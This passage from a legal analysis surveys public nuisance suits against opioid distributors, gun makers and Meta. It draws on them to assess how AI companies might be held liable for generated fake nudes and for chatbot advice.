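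The distributors also raised the limits on pharmacies' opioid orders. AmerisourceBergen adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were its "primary business," and the DEA cut that pharmacy off less than a year later. An employee warned other pharmacies that they were near their limits so they could request increases and avoid being reported to the DEA. Some McKesson employees called their company's increases "almost automatic." Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders over the limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

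Between 2006 and 2014, distributors shipped the equivalent of 122 pills for every resident of Cabell County, where most of Huntington lies. More than one resident in ten became addicted at some point, and 1,002 people in the county died of opioid overdoses between 2001 and 2018. In some years the top 1 percent of prescribers prescribed more than 40 percent of the doses. One doctor, who eventually lost his license, prescribed over 14 million between 1997 and 2017. The distributors had access to data that would have identified him, and a pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of heavy prescribers that included him.

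### The split in the courts

Most defendants settled, so only a few cases produced judgments or rulings from a high court. These are the main ones brought by governments:

| Plaintiff | Defendants | Result at trial | Later ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Johnson & Johnson | $465 million | Reversed, 2021 |
| Trumbull and Lake Counties, Ohio | Walgreens, CVS, Walmart | $650 million and an injunction | Vacated, 2025 |
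| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia | AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health, McKesson | Nothing; plaintiffs sought $2.5 billion | Vacated, 2025, for the trial court to reconsider |
| Baltimore | AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), McKesson | $152 million | Vacated, 2026 |
| Anne Arundel County, Maryland | Pharmacies and pharmacy benefit managers | No trial | Claim rejected, 2026 |

Oklahoma sued three groups of opioid manufacturers in 2017. Purdue Pharma settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million, and Johnson & Johnson went to trial on public nuisance alone. After 33 days of evidence, the judge found that the company had run misleading marketing campaigns that played down the danger of addiction. He ordered it to pay $572 million, then cut this to $465 million because of a calculation error, according to Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million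 Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021). The money was to fund 21 government programs for one year. The state appealed, seeking twenty years of funding, about $9.3 billion.

In *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma rejected the state's entire public nuisance claim over opioids by five votes to one. The majority called it a product liability claim in substance, because the state's complaint was that the company had failed to warn of its drugs' dangers. Oklahoma's nuisance statute covers anything unlawful that endangers the health or safety of a community, wording broad enough to include opioids. But the court relied on a century of its own decisions, which had applied the statute only to crimes and to harms connected with property, such as a leaking pipeline.

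The majority thought that people who misuse a medicine suffer individual injuries, as the Rhode Island court had said of children poisoned by lead. It explained in more detail than the Rhode Island court why the manufacturer lacked control. After Johnson & Johnson sold a drug, wholesalers decided where it went, doctors decided who should have it, pharmacies dispensed it, and patients decided whether to take it as directed. The company had also sold only 3 percent of the opioids prescribed in the state, but the trial judge had held it responsible for the harm done by all of them. The majority also worried that, because a nuisance claim has no time limit, a manufacturer could be liable for a product forever.

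Johnson & Johnson's strongest fact was that it made only 3 percent of Oklahoma's prescription opioid sales. The trial judge had treated the harm as indivisible, as the California courts did with lead paint. The Oklahoma Supreme Court could have corrected this by reducing the award, but it instead barred public nuisance claims over lawful products altogether.

**Ohio.** Trumbull and Lake counties, east of Cleveland, sued the pharmacy chains Walgreens, CVS and Walmart for filling illicit prescriptions without proper controls. A jury found for the counties, and the federal judge ordered the chains to pay $650 million for abatement and to change how they dispensed opioids. On appeal, the federal court certified a question to the Supreme Court of Ohio, asking it to settle a point of state law.

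The Ohio Supreme Court held in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024) that a state statute had abolished the counties' nuisance claim. In 2002 the court had let Cincinnati bring a nuisance suit against gun makers, and the legislature responded by amending the state's product liability act. The act abolishes all product liability claims based on judge-made law, and its amended definition of a product liability claim "also includes" any public nuisance claim over the design, marketing, distribution or sale of a product. The counties argued that this covered only suits for damages, since the first part of the definition mentions damages, and that they had asked for abatement. Justice Deters rejected this argument. He reasoned that the word "also" creates a second category of claims, and that the passage about nuisance does not require the plaintiff to seek damages or allege a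 defect. Two justices dissented on this point. They saw money for treatment centers as a way of ending the nuisance rather than as damages, so they thought the act did not cover the counties' claim.

Deters also accepted that the act can abolish every judge-made claim about products and bring back only some of them in statutory form, so a government that loses its nuisance claim is not guaranteed a substitute. In *Trumbull Cnty., Ohio v. Purdue Pharma, L.P* (2025), the Sixth Circuit vacated the $650 million order against the pharmacy chains and dissolved the injunction, although no one had found that their pharmacies behaved well.

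Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, lost their nuisance case against opioid distributors at trial. The judge heard 70 witnesses in 2021 and ruled in 2022 that nuisance law did not cover the distribution of medicines. He also found that the distributors had substantially complied with federal law, and that doctors, pharmacists and people who diverted the drugs had broken the chain of causation. The Fourth Circuit certified a question to West Virginia's high court, but according to the law firm Dechert, a majority declined to answer it in May 2025, citing disputed findings of fact.

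The Fourth Circuit then had to predict how the state's judges would rule. In October 2025, Judge Keenan wrote for a unanimous panel that they would allow the claim. West Virginia defines a public nuisance broadly, as something that hurts or inconveniences "an indefinite number of persons," and its high court had never excluded products. Its trial judges had repeatedly let opioid cases go forward. Keenan distinguished the Ohio decision because it rested on a statute that West Virginia lacks, and the Maine decision because the plaintiffs there were private hospitals, which had lost for lack of a special injury. The Oklahoma decision did conflict with hers, but the court there was interpreting Oklahoma's statute.

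In Keenan's view, the trial judge had also misread the distributors' duties. He thought they only had to avoid pharmacies that were practically part of the illegal market, but the rules require them to examine each order. He had therefore never properly weighed the evidence about rising limits, and his findings on fault and causation could not stand.

Keenan applied a rule common to many states to the acts of doctors and dealers. A careless company stays liable for what others do next if it could reasonably have foreseen their acts. A later act breaks the chain of causation only if it operates independently and becomes the sole cause, and the defendant has to prove that. This will be hard to prove for a distributor that keeps raising the limit for a pharmacy with a notorious local doctor. Johnson & Johnson was almost completely separated from the patient by comparison, though the Oklahoma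 court treated the chain as a question of control and did not ask what was foreseeable.

Keenan also disagreed with Oklahoma about the remedy. The local governments wanted $2.5 billion over 15 years for treatment, prevention, drug courts and job training. The Oklahoma judges had said that such a payment would not abate anything, since addiction would continue and the company had already stopped promoting opioids. Keenan treated addiction and its effects as the condition to be abated, and saw no way to repair widespread harm without spending money. The trial court can still reject parts of the plan or find for the distributors again on the facts. It was not persuaded by the plaintiffs' expert, a former DEA investigator who had proposed six other formulas for the order limits. The Fourth Circuit's prediction also does not bind West Virginia's courts.

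**Maryland.** The most recent high court ruling went against the governments. Anne Arundel County had sued pharmacies and pharmacy benefit managers, which run prescription drug coverage for insurers, for helping to flood the market with opioids. In *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland*, Justice Booth (2026) held in March that the defendants' licensed work could not be a public nuisance. She rejected their argument that a nuisance must be connected with land, but found that their conduct did not affect a common public right. Even if it had, the court would have declined to extend the doctrine to a field that state and federal agencies already regulated closely. Booth described public nuisance in Maryland as a basis for prosecution or an injunction, and her court had never let a government collect damages for it.

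A day later the same court rejected climate change claims by Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County against oil companies, mainly because federal law governs interstate pollution. It also relied on its opioid ruling, according to the Office of the State Reporter's *Amicus Curiarum* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore's $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026) reported that in April the court threw out the verdict Baltimore had won against two distributors. According to the Miami Herald, the court did so in a brief order and sent the case back to the trial court. The order did not discuss how the distributors' conduct differed from that of the pharmacies in Anne Arundel's opioid case.

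Conduit Street's *Deep Dive* (2026), published by the state's association of counties, reported that some justices thought the majority had gone too far and reasoned inconsistently. Andre Davis, a former federal judge and Baltimore city solicitor, told The Daily Record (2026) that nuisance claims were still possible but would need "a very careful case-by-case analysis."

Lower courts elsewhere have been more receptive. Federal judges have let nuisance claims proceed in Alaska and in King County, Washington, and in 2022 a federal judge held Walgreens liable for contributing to the opioid epidemic in San Francisco. Walgreens then settled for $230 million. But four state high courts have now ruled on opioid nuisance claims, in Oklahoma, Ohio, Maine and Maryland, and the plaintiffs lost in all four.

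### Settlements in the meantime

The industry had agreed to pay most of the money before these rulings. In July 2021, four months before the Oklahoma reversal, the three big distributors offered up to $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson offered up to $5 billion over nine. The sums depended on how many states and local governments signed up, so attorneys general pressed their counties to join. CVS, Walgreens, Walmart, Teva and Allergan later agreed to pay roughly $20 billion together. Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, agreed to pay about $7.4 billion in a bankruptcy plan that replaced one the Supreme Court had rejected in 2024. The national total is more than $50 billion.

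The negotiators of the opioid settlements had learned from the tobacco settlement. Under the agreement with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson, at least 85 percent of the money paid to state and local governments must be spent on addressing the epidemic, for example through treatment, prevention and drugs that reverse overdoses. Unlike the tobacco payments, which rise and fall with cigarette shipments, these payments do not depend on opioid sales.

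Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids. The distributors had to stop sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders, and to cut off and report pharmacies that showed signs of diversion. They also had to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their data and shares it with state regulators. Without the clearinghouse, a pharmacy could have bought from all three distributors and kept each order small enough to look normal. Better monitoring by one company would not have fixed this, and neither would a judgment against one distributor.

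### Usage logs and suspicious orders

A company that runs a generative model on its own servers is in a position much like an opioid distributor's. It can flag an account that keeps asking for sexual images of real people, hold the request, have an employee review it, and then suspend the account or let it continue. Records of those decisions would be the obvious evidence in a nuisance case. Prosecutors would want to know how many accounts the company flagged and how many it stopped, as Huntington's lawyers did with the 775 orders. They would also look for the equivalent of the rising limits, such as a filter the company loosened after customers complained. If a tiny share of accounts produced most of the illegal images, the company would have trouble explaining why it had not found those accounts.

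In one respect the model maker's position is worse. A distributor sees quantities and learns about patients only through other people's data, whereas the maker of a hosted model has both the request and the finished image, with no doctor or pharmacist between it and the user. Most of the third parties that Johnson & Johnson could not control would be absent from such a case. The user who asks for the image would remain, but under West Virginia's rule the company would have to show that the request was unforeseeable, which is hard after thousands of similar requests. If a deployer buys access to another company's model, the model maker could argue that it only supplied the deployer, as the distributors in Huntington argued about their pharmacies.

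Opioid distributors had a legal duty to look for suspicious orders. If they broke it, a court could find their conduct unreasonable without weighing its benefits against the harm. American law has no general counterpart for AI companies, which do not have to register with an agency or report suspicious users to it. Unless a state could show that an AI company had broken some other law, such as a ban on making nonconsensual intimate images, a judge would have to weigh the harm against the model's usefulness, which is considerable for a general assistant used by hundreds of millions of people. An AI company might also protect itself by monitoring its users less closely, but a distributor could not lawfully protect itself by monitoring orders less closely.

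A clearinghouse would also make sense for AI, because a user banned by one company can switch to another the same day. Sharing chat records raises privacy problems that sharing pill counts does not, so a court or settlement would probably have to limit the clearinghouse to account identifiers and the type of abuse.

### When a statute displaces the claim

In Ohio, a nuisance suit against a model maker could fail before anyone examined the model's logs. The Ohio Product Liability Act bars common-law nuisance claims that a product's design, supply, marketing or sale interferes with a public right, and a complaint about a badly designed image generator closely fits that description. Ohio's attorney general could not avoid the act by asking only for an order to change the model, because the act applies whatever remedy the state seeks.

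The defense works only if a generative model is a product, which is unsettled. AI companies facing injury suits have good reason to call their model a service, since that would defeat the product liability claims. In an Ohio nuisance suit, the same companies would want to call it a product. A company can argue both positions in the alternative, but winning a ruling on one would hurt it on the other. Plaintiffs have the opposite problem, especially if the same complaint calls a chatbot a defective product in one count and a nuisance in the next.

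The reasoning of the Oklahoma and Maryland courts is harder to apply to AI companies. Oklahoma's judges stressed that opioids are lawful and useful, and they kept nuisance liability for defendants whose conduct is criminal, citing an older case about obscene material. A state could argue that producing illegal sexual images is criminal conduct of this kind if it can show that the company, and not only the user, broke the law. Maryland's court declined to interfere with an industry that already had licensing boards, inspections and reporting rules. AI companies are far less regulated, but if Congress or the states license them, the licenses could become a defense against nuisance suits.

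Legislatures can also create nuisance claims. Booth noted that Maryland had recently passed a statute defining the sale of firearm-related products as a public nuisance in some circumstances. She saw an advantage in such laws because they give businesses fair warning and judges a standard to apply.

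## Gun makers, criminal users and a statutory immunity

In November 1998, the month the big cigarette companies signed their national settlement, Chicago and Cook County sued 18 handgun makers, 4 distributors and 11 dealers for public nuisance. Boston, Cincinnati, Gary, Philadelphia, New York and other cities brought similar suits around the same time. Several courts dismissed them, and in 2005 Congress barred most such suits.

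The cities' lawsuits against gun makers are the closest precedent for claims about the misuse of AI. The cities sued over harm done by criminals who shot people with a lawful product, and the gun companies answered that the criminals were to blame. The maker of a generative model can make the same argument about a user who harms someone with the model.

### Why Chicago lost

Chicago restricted handguns tightly, but the dealers it sued were all outside the city. It alleged that the manufacturers and distributors knowingly oversupplied places with looser laws, expecting buyers to carry the guns into Chicago. It also alleged that dealers sold to customers whose words or behavior showed they meant to break the law, and it described undercover police operations in the dealers' stores. Federal tracing data linked 1.2 percent of the country's dealers to 57 percent of traced guns. The city and county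 wanted more than $433 million for five years of policing, emergency care and prosecutions, and an order restricting sales, for example by banning repeat sales to the same customer within 30 days.

In *City of Chicago v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the city's public nuisance claim on several grounds. Justice Garman, writing for the court, doubted that the public has a right to be free from the threat that some people will commit crimes. She thought such a right resembled each person's right not to be assaulted, asserted on behalf of the whole city. She also thought it would let governments sue brewers over drunk drivers, an example that Rhode Island's judges later borrowed in the lead paint case. The court found no authority for the right but did not finally decide whether it exists, because the claim failed for other reasons.

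One reason was that the companies had not acted unreasonably. The court held that in a heavily regulated industry, a business that follows valid regulations creates a public nuisance only if it is negligent. Chicago had not alleged specific violations by these defendants. It also could not rely on negligence, because the court found that manufacturers and distributors owed the public no duty to keep their guns away from criminals. The court accepted that some criminals would inevitably get guns and hurt people. But it thought that such a duty would be an immense burden with speculative benefits, since criminals could buy other companies' guns from other dealers.

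The dealers were closer to the crimes, so the court considered causation in their case. It did not treat control as a separate requirement, and it was willing to assume that their sales were a cause in fact of the harm. The court still ruled for the dealers because the nuisance consisted of many crimes by people they did not control, and it did not think a reasonable dealer would have foreseen that result.

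This is the least convincing part of the opinion. A dealer who sells to a customer who has hinted at an illegal purpose can foresee a crime, or many crimes if such sales are regular. The court's worry about unlimited liability explains the result better. It quoted a New York appeals court that had rejected a similar suit by the state in 2003 and predicted that a "creative mind" could connect almost any social harm to the way some industry sells its lawful products. The Illinois judges thought legislators should weigh the harm done by guns against their usefulness.

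The court also refused to let the city recover the ordinary cost of police and emergency services, which taxpayers already fund. A city that sues an AI company over the cost of investigating fake nudes would face the same objection in Illinois. It would do better to ask for the cost of removing the images, because the court distinguished abatement costs from the cost of routine services.

Other courts were more receptive. Ohio's high court let Cincinnati's suit proceed in 2002, before the legislature intervened, and Indiana's did the same for Gary in 2003. The Indiana court held that a lawful business can be a nuisance if it operates in a way that imposes costs on others. FindLaw's *A Defeat in Illinois for Suits Asking the Gun Industry* cited the Illinois rulings as evidence that states could limit these suits on their own, but Congress limited them by federal statute.

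### The 2005 act, step by step

President Bush signed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act on October 26, 2005. In its findings, in the United States Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), Congress warned that "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might expand liability in ways no legislature had intended.

The act bars claims against manufacturers and sellers of guns or ammunition, and against the industry's trade associations, when the claim results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. Neither governments nor private parties can bring such a claim in state or federal court. The act covers abatement and injunctions as well as damages, so a city cannot avoid it by asking only for a change in sales practices. It also required judges to dismiss pending cases immediately.

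The plaintiff can then try to fit the case into one of six exceptions. For example, a buyer can sue for breach of contract, and a victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows or should know is likely to use it dangerously. Another exception covers defective products, but it is of little use to crime victims. If someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the statute treats that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury, even if a safer design would have prevented the shot.

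Most of the litigation concerns the predicate exception, which lets a case go ahead if the company knowingly broke a state or federal law about selling or marketing guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the plaintiff's injury. New York City tried to use it to save a suit it had filed in 2000 under the state's general criminal nuisance law. In 2008 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled against the city. It held that the exception covers statutes that expressly regulate firearms, that courts have applied to gun sales, or that clearly concern the buying and selling of guns, and that the nuisance law fit none of these categories.

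### Mexico and the rules on helping a criminal

Mexico sued seven American gun makers in 2021. The country has one gun store, and its government says up to 90 percent of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. To overcome the makers' immunity under the 2005 act, Mexico argued that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by American dealers, and that this was a federal crime that could serve as the predicate violation.

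Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers and failed to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales. It also claimed that they designed and marketed guns to attract the cartels. Colt, for instance, sold a pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

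Justice Kagan explained that a person aids and abets a crime by taking an active step to further it, intending to help it succeed. Failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough without an independent duty to act. A merchant who sells to everyone does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. If plaintiffs allege help with a category of crimes without identifying particular ones, the help must be "pervasive, systemic, and culpable."

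Kagan contrasted two earlier cases. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied a small-town doctor with at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed. The company gave him discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after federal officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. In 2023 the Court rejected a suit against Twitter and other social media companies over a terrorist attack by the Islamic State. Those companies knew that the group's supporters used their services but gave them no special treatment.

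Mexico's case resembled the one against Twitter. By Mexico's own account, the gun makers supplied honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms, through independent distributors. Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law. It had plausibly alleged that the makers knew some dealers were corrupt and could have done more to find them, but Kagan considered this indifference and not assistance. The military-style rifles and the guns with Spanish-language names also appealed to many law-abiding customers.

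The justices did not decide whether the makers had proximately caused Mexico's losses. Justice Thomas suggested that plaintiffs might need an earlier verdict establishing the predicate violation, which would make the exception almost unusable. Justice Jackson put more weight on Mexico's failure to identify any statute the makers had broken. Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit* quotes her as saying that Mexico was faulting the industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit."

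### Duties written by legislatures

New York had already prohibited some of those practices. In 2021 it passed a nuisance statute for the gun industry, designed to satisfy the predicate exception. The statute bars gun companies from knowingly or recklessly contributing to a condition that endangers public health or safety in the state, through conduct that is unlawful or "unreasonable under all the circumstances." It also requires them to use reasonable controls and procedures to prevent people from possessing, using or selling their products unlawfully in New York, a duty very much like the one the Illinois judges had refused to impose.

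The industry sued before the state had enforced the law and lost in the Second Circuit in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025), five weeks after the Mexico decision. The companies argued that the exception covers only concrete obligations, such as keeping accurate sales records, and that including a general duty to behave reasonably would revive the lawsuits Congress had meant to end. New York replied that Congress had objected to judges inventing liability, not to legislatures enacting it. Judge Lee found some support for both readings of the federal act's purpose but concluded that its text favored the state. New York's statute expressly regulates guns, and the federal act introduces its record-keeping example with the word "including," so the example does not limit the exception. Jackson's concurrence in the Mexico case also supports New York, since she read the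 exception as preserving duties chosen by the people rather than the courts.

New York's victory was narrow because the companies had challenged the law as a whole, which required them to show that it could never be valid. One valid application was enough to defeat them, and Lee gave the example of a company that knowingly skips background checks and sells to a banned buyer, who then shoots someone. She left open whether the law can be applied when New York proves only recklessness, since the federal exception requires a knowing violation. Judge Jacobs agreed with the result but called the law "a broad public nuisance statute," according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law allowing lawsuits* (2025), and left room for challenges to particular uses of it. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Letitia James*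 (2026) shows that the Court declined to hear the companies' appeal on June 15, 2026, which is not a ruling on the law.

Chicago is again suing a gun maker, Glock. In its *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), the city cited the New York ruling and said an Illinois statute is similar to New York's.

A legislature could do the same for AI by requiring companies to use reasonable controls against unlawful images, and Minnesota has already legislated on tools that digitally undress people. Prosecutors suing under such a law would not have to persuade a judge to create a new duty. A general reasonableness standard would leave companies unsure which filters were good enough, but the Second Circuit rejected a similar complaint from gun companies about New York's law, holding that it was not too vague on its face.

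### Who pulls the trigger

A gun maker does not fire the gun, but when a user asks a hosted model for a fake nude, the company's own computers make the picture. An intervening act has to come after the defendant's conduct, and the user's request comes before it. Where making the image is itself unlawful, no later crime separates the company from the unlawful act. The company can argue that the user deserves most of the blame, but both can be causes of the same harm.

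The company has a better argument if the user then posts the picture or sends it to classmates, because that is a later act by the user, much like a gun buyer's. Under the West Virginia rule from the opioid litigation, the company would still be liable if it could have foreseen the posting. Posting is easy to foresee when someone requests a sexual picture of a named person. A judge who followed the Illinois opinion might be more lenient toward the company.

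AI companies can also use the Illinois court's point that criminals would buy guns elsewhere, since a user can run an open-weight model at home. The argument is relevant to whether an order against one company would reduce the total number of fake nudes, but it is a weak defense to a claim about pictures that the company's own model provably made.

The difference between guns and models does not help plaintiffs show that a public right was violated, because that depends on whom the picture harms, regardless of who made it. Chicago had a stronger argument, that gun crime frightened the whole city, and it still failed to persuade the Illinois Supreme Court.

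For aiding and abetting, a company whose model draws the illegal picture has done something active, whereas Twitter could argue that it had only failed to remove other people's posts. But the plaintiff must also prove intent, and a company that runs the same software for every customer looks more like the gun makers than like the pharmacy in Direct Sales. The plaintiff would need evidence closer to that case, such as proof that the company knew certain accounts were making illegal images and offered them a discount on a larger plan. Usage records would let a plaintiff identify those accounts, which Mexico could not do with the gun dealers in its case.

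Many plaintiffs will not need this theory. Mexico relied on it only because the 2005 act blocked its ordinary negligence claims. Congress has passed no similar law for AI companies, though these companies may invoke Section 230. A state suing for nuisance can rely on an AI company's own unreasonable conduct without proving that the company joined in a user's crime.

The comparison with guns is much closer when a model gives accurate information that someone later uses to do harm. Suppose a chatbot lawfully and correctly explains how to defeat a type of lock, and the user commits a burglary a week later. The argument that the criminal would have committed the crime anyway is stronger here than it was for guns, because the same explanation may be in a library book.

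The plaintiff has a stronger case if the user described the plan before the chatbot helped. A chatbot that explains how to get past a lock after the user has said which house he plans to burgle resembles a gun dealer who completes a sale after hearing what the customer intends. Congress preserved negligent entrustment claims against gun sellers for that situation, and the Illinois court left open whether a dealer could be liable for an individual sale of this kind. The analogy is imperfect because the company's employees may never read the conversation, so the company could deny that it knew of the plan. The company would have more difficulty denying that it should have known if its own filters had flagged the conversation.

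## New Mexico's nuisance judgment against Meta

New Mexico has extended public nuisance law from paint, pills and guns to software. On August 6, 2026, Bryan Biedscheid, the chief judge of a state trial court in Santa Fe, held that the way Meta ran Facebook and Instagram was a public nuisance. He ordered the company to put $567 million into an abatement fund and to change how it treats teenage users for five years. A jury had already imposed $375 million in penalties in March, so the total is $942 million. No court had previously entered a full judgment of this kind against a software platform. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) gives his reasons and addresses most of the objections that had defeated other governments' claims.

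### Two trials

Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued Meta in December 2023 for public nuisance and for violating the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's consumer protection law. Judge Biedscheid split the case, and a jury heard the consumer protection claim from February 2 to March 24, 2026. That claim concerned what Meta had told young users about the platforms' risks. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors counted 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

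That count equals about two-fifths of the roughly 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram in an average month between 2018 and 2024. If the jurors had counted misleading statements instead of misled users, the penalty would probably have been a small fraction of $375 million.

Biedscheid then tried the nuisance claim himself between May 4 and May 22. Much of the most damaging evidence came from Meta's own files. Company tests in June 2019 found that Instagram recommended teenagers' accounts to people who already followed minors. Teenagers made up 26 percent of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them. In 2020 an employee wrote that the feature suggesting people to connect with was responsible for 80 percent of the contacts between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. A 2022 internal presentation reported that 18.3 percent of Instagram's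 teenage users showed signs of problematic use over a single week.

### The factory and its smoke

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory in order to limit what the judge could order. They argued that a court can make such a factory stop its emissions and repair the harm they caused, but should not close it, obstruct its production, or make its owner treat health problems the emissions did not cause. They added that the harm had to be to a right common to the public. Judge Biedscheid accepted all of this but still ruled against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, likened the result to a toxic waste cleanup.

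The comparison helped answer the objection that had defeated Rhode Island's lead paint case. Meta stressed that its services are private. Biedscheid replied that the harm, like smoke, reaches people and institutions outside the platforms. An assistant principal in Albuquerque described a girl who hid in the bathroom instead of going to class because someone was sexually exploiting her online. A psychiatrist testified that children in crisis were sleeping in emergency room hallways while waiting for beds. State investigators needed a warrant to open about 75 percent of Meta's reports of suspected child abuse, because nobody at Meta had looked at them before sending them.

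Biedscheid quoted the same Restatement passage about a polluted stream that the Rhode Island judges had relied on, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He compared overloaded schools, hospitals and police to the fish that nobody in the community could catch any more. The problem with this comparison is that almost any widespread injury, including drunk driving, costs hospitals and police something. New Mexico's best evidence was more specific than a general rise in costs. The extra warrants, for example, resulted directly from how Meta chose to run its reporting system.

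Biedscheid's second ground did not depend on public institutions. New Mexico's statute covers anything that someone knowingly does, without lawful authority, that affects "any number of citizens" and either injures public health, safety, morals or welfare or interferes with public rights. Injury to public health is enough by itself. Meta pointed out that the state's nuisance cases had involved shared resources, such as a river, the air or groundwater. Biedscheid answered with a 1940 decision in which the state's supreme court allowed a suit to stop an unskilled person from practicing medicine, a nuisance that had nothing to do with land. The statute makes his conclusion easier to defend in New Mexico but harder to apply in other states. A state can also lose despite a broadly worded statute, as Oklahoma did in its opioid case.

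### Other platforms and other causes

A 2024 Pew Research Center survey found that 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 percent TikTok, 50 percent Instagram and 20 percent Facebook. The state's own representative testified that criminals carry out sextortion, threatening to release someone's nude pictures unless the victim pays, mainly on Snapchat. Biedscheid thought the amount of use mattered less than whether it led to bullying, lost sleep or contact with predators. Educators had told him that Instagram caused them the most trouble.

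Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause must be a significant link to the harm but need not be its only explanation. Biedscheid also found the California lead paint ruling persuasive on this point. He therefore concluded that Meta had substantially contributed to the nuisance, even though its rivals had too.

Meta also argued that poverty, abuse, neglect and many other factors damage young New Mexicans' mental health. The judge agreed, but applied the eggshell plaintiff rule, under which a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the full injury. Courts normally apply that rule to one victim, and he stretched it considerably by applying it to a state's entire teenage population. But the underlying idea is sound, since a company should not owe less for harming children who were already vulnerable.

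Biedscheid gave less attention to the criminals' role. The Illinois court had refused to hold gun dealers responsible for many crimes by people they did not control, but Biedscheid included sexual exploitation in the pollution without analyzing the predators' crimes as intervening acts. He rejected Meta's argument that a shortage of police was an independent cause of the exploitation, comparing the company to a physical business that is liable for repeated lawbreaking on its premises. Meta's internal documents made this easier because they showed that its software introduced the adults to the children.

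Biedscheid found Meta's conduct unreasonable partly because the jury had found 75,000 statutory violations, and breaking a statute is one of the Restatement's tests. The jury had decided that Meta misled its users, however, while the nuisance was mostly about how the platforms work. He linked the two by finding that poor disclosure had contributed to the nuisance, since parents and teachers could not guard against risks they did not know about. He also held that Meta's conduct was unreasonable under the Restatement's other tests, so an appeal on this point alone would not overturn the judgment. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defense as well.

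### One child in ten

The state's main statistical witness was Zachary Ward, an expert in decision science and health science. He analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusted for other influences the survey recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. He estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern that would not exist without social media, and that this group makes up 21 percent of those in the age range who have any mental health concern.

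On Ward's figures, about 480 of every 1,000 children of that age have a mental health concern, and about 100 of those 480 would have none without social media. Nobody can identify those 100, but the state does not have to, because the cost of screening and treating children depends on how many there are, not on who they are. States suing the tobacco companies had planned to estimate their Medicaid costs in the same way.

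A parent suing over one child must show that the child is probably among the 100. If nothing else is known about the child, the chance is 21 percent, and a civil plaintiff needs more than 50. Since nearly all teenagers use social media, a share of 21 percent corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.27, well below the threshold of 2 that lawyers use for individual claims. None of Ward's estimates for particular problems gets there:

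| Problem | Share of cases attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Too little sleep | 15% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Disordered eating, middle school students | 40% |

These figures do not defeat the parent's case either, because they average light and heavy users together and leave out children whose existing illness social media made worse. A child's records may show that the symptoms began after months of scrolling until 3 a.m. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million in damages to a woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Meta has appealed and Google, which owns YouTube, plans to. Meta says teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app."

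With a less common product, the statistics can favor the individual instead. Suppose that one teenager in ten confides heavily in a chatbot, and that doing so doubles the risk of depression. The chatbot would have caused half of the depression among these heavy users, which puts each depressed user at the threshold. But chatbots would account for only about 9 percent of all teenage depression, so a state's claim for the cost of treatment would be much smaller than New Mexico's.

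Three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid thought they had taken too narrow a view, and preferred to weigh the studies together with state health data and the experience of doctors who treat children. A fourth expert, Justin McCrary, criticized Ward's calculations, but Biedscheid found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete.

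The state did not have to prove its case "definitively," since a civil case needs only a probability. But the objection deserves more weight than he gave it. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish teenagers made unhappy by social media from unhappy teenagers who turn to it, and Ward could adjust only for factors the survey asked about. The psychologist Jean Twenge, another of the state's experts, partly addressed this problem. She testified that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that in experiments people who cut back become less lonely and depressed. Ward's percentages are still sensitive to the size of the effect. If the true relative risk were 1.1 instead of 1.27, the share would fall from 21 percent to about 9.

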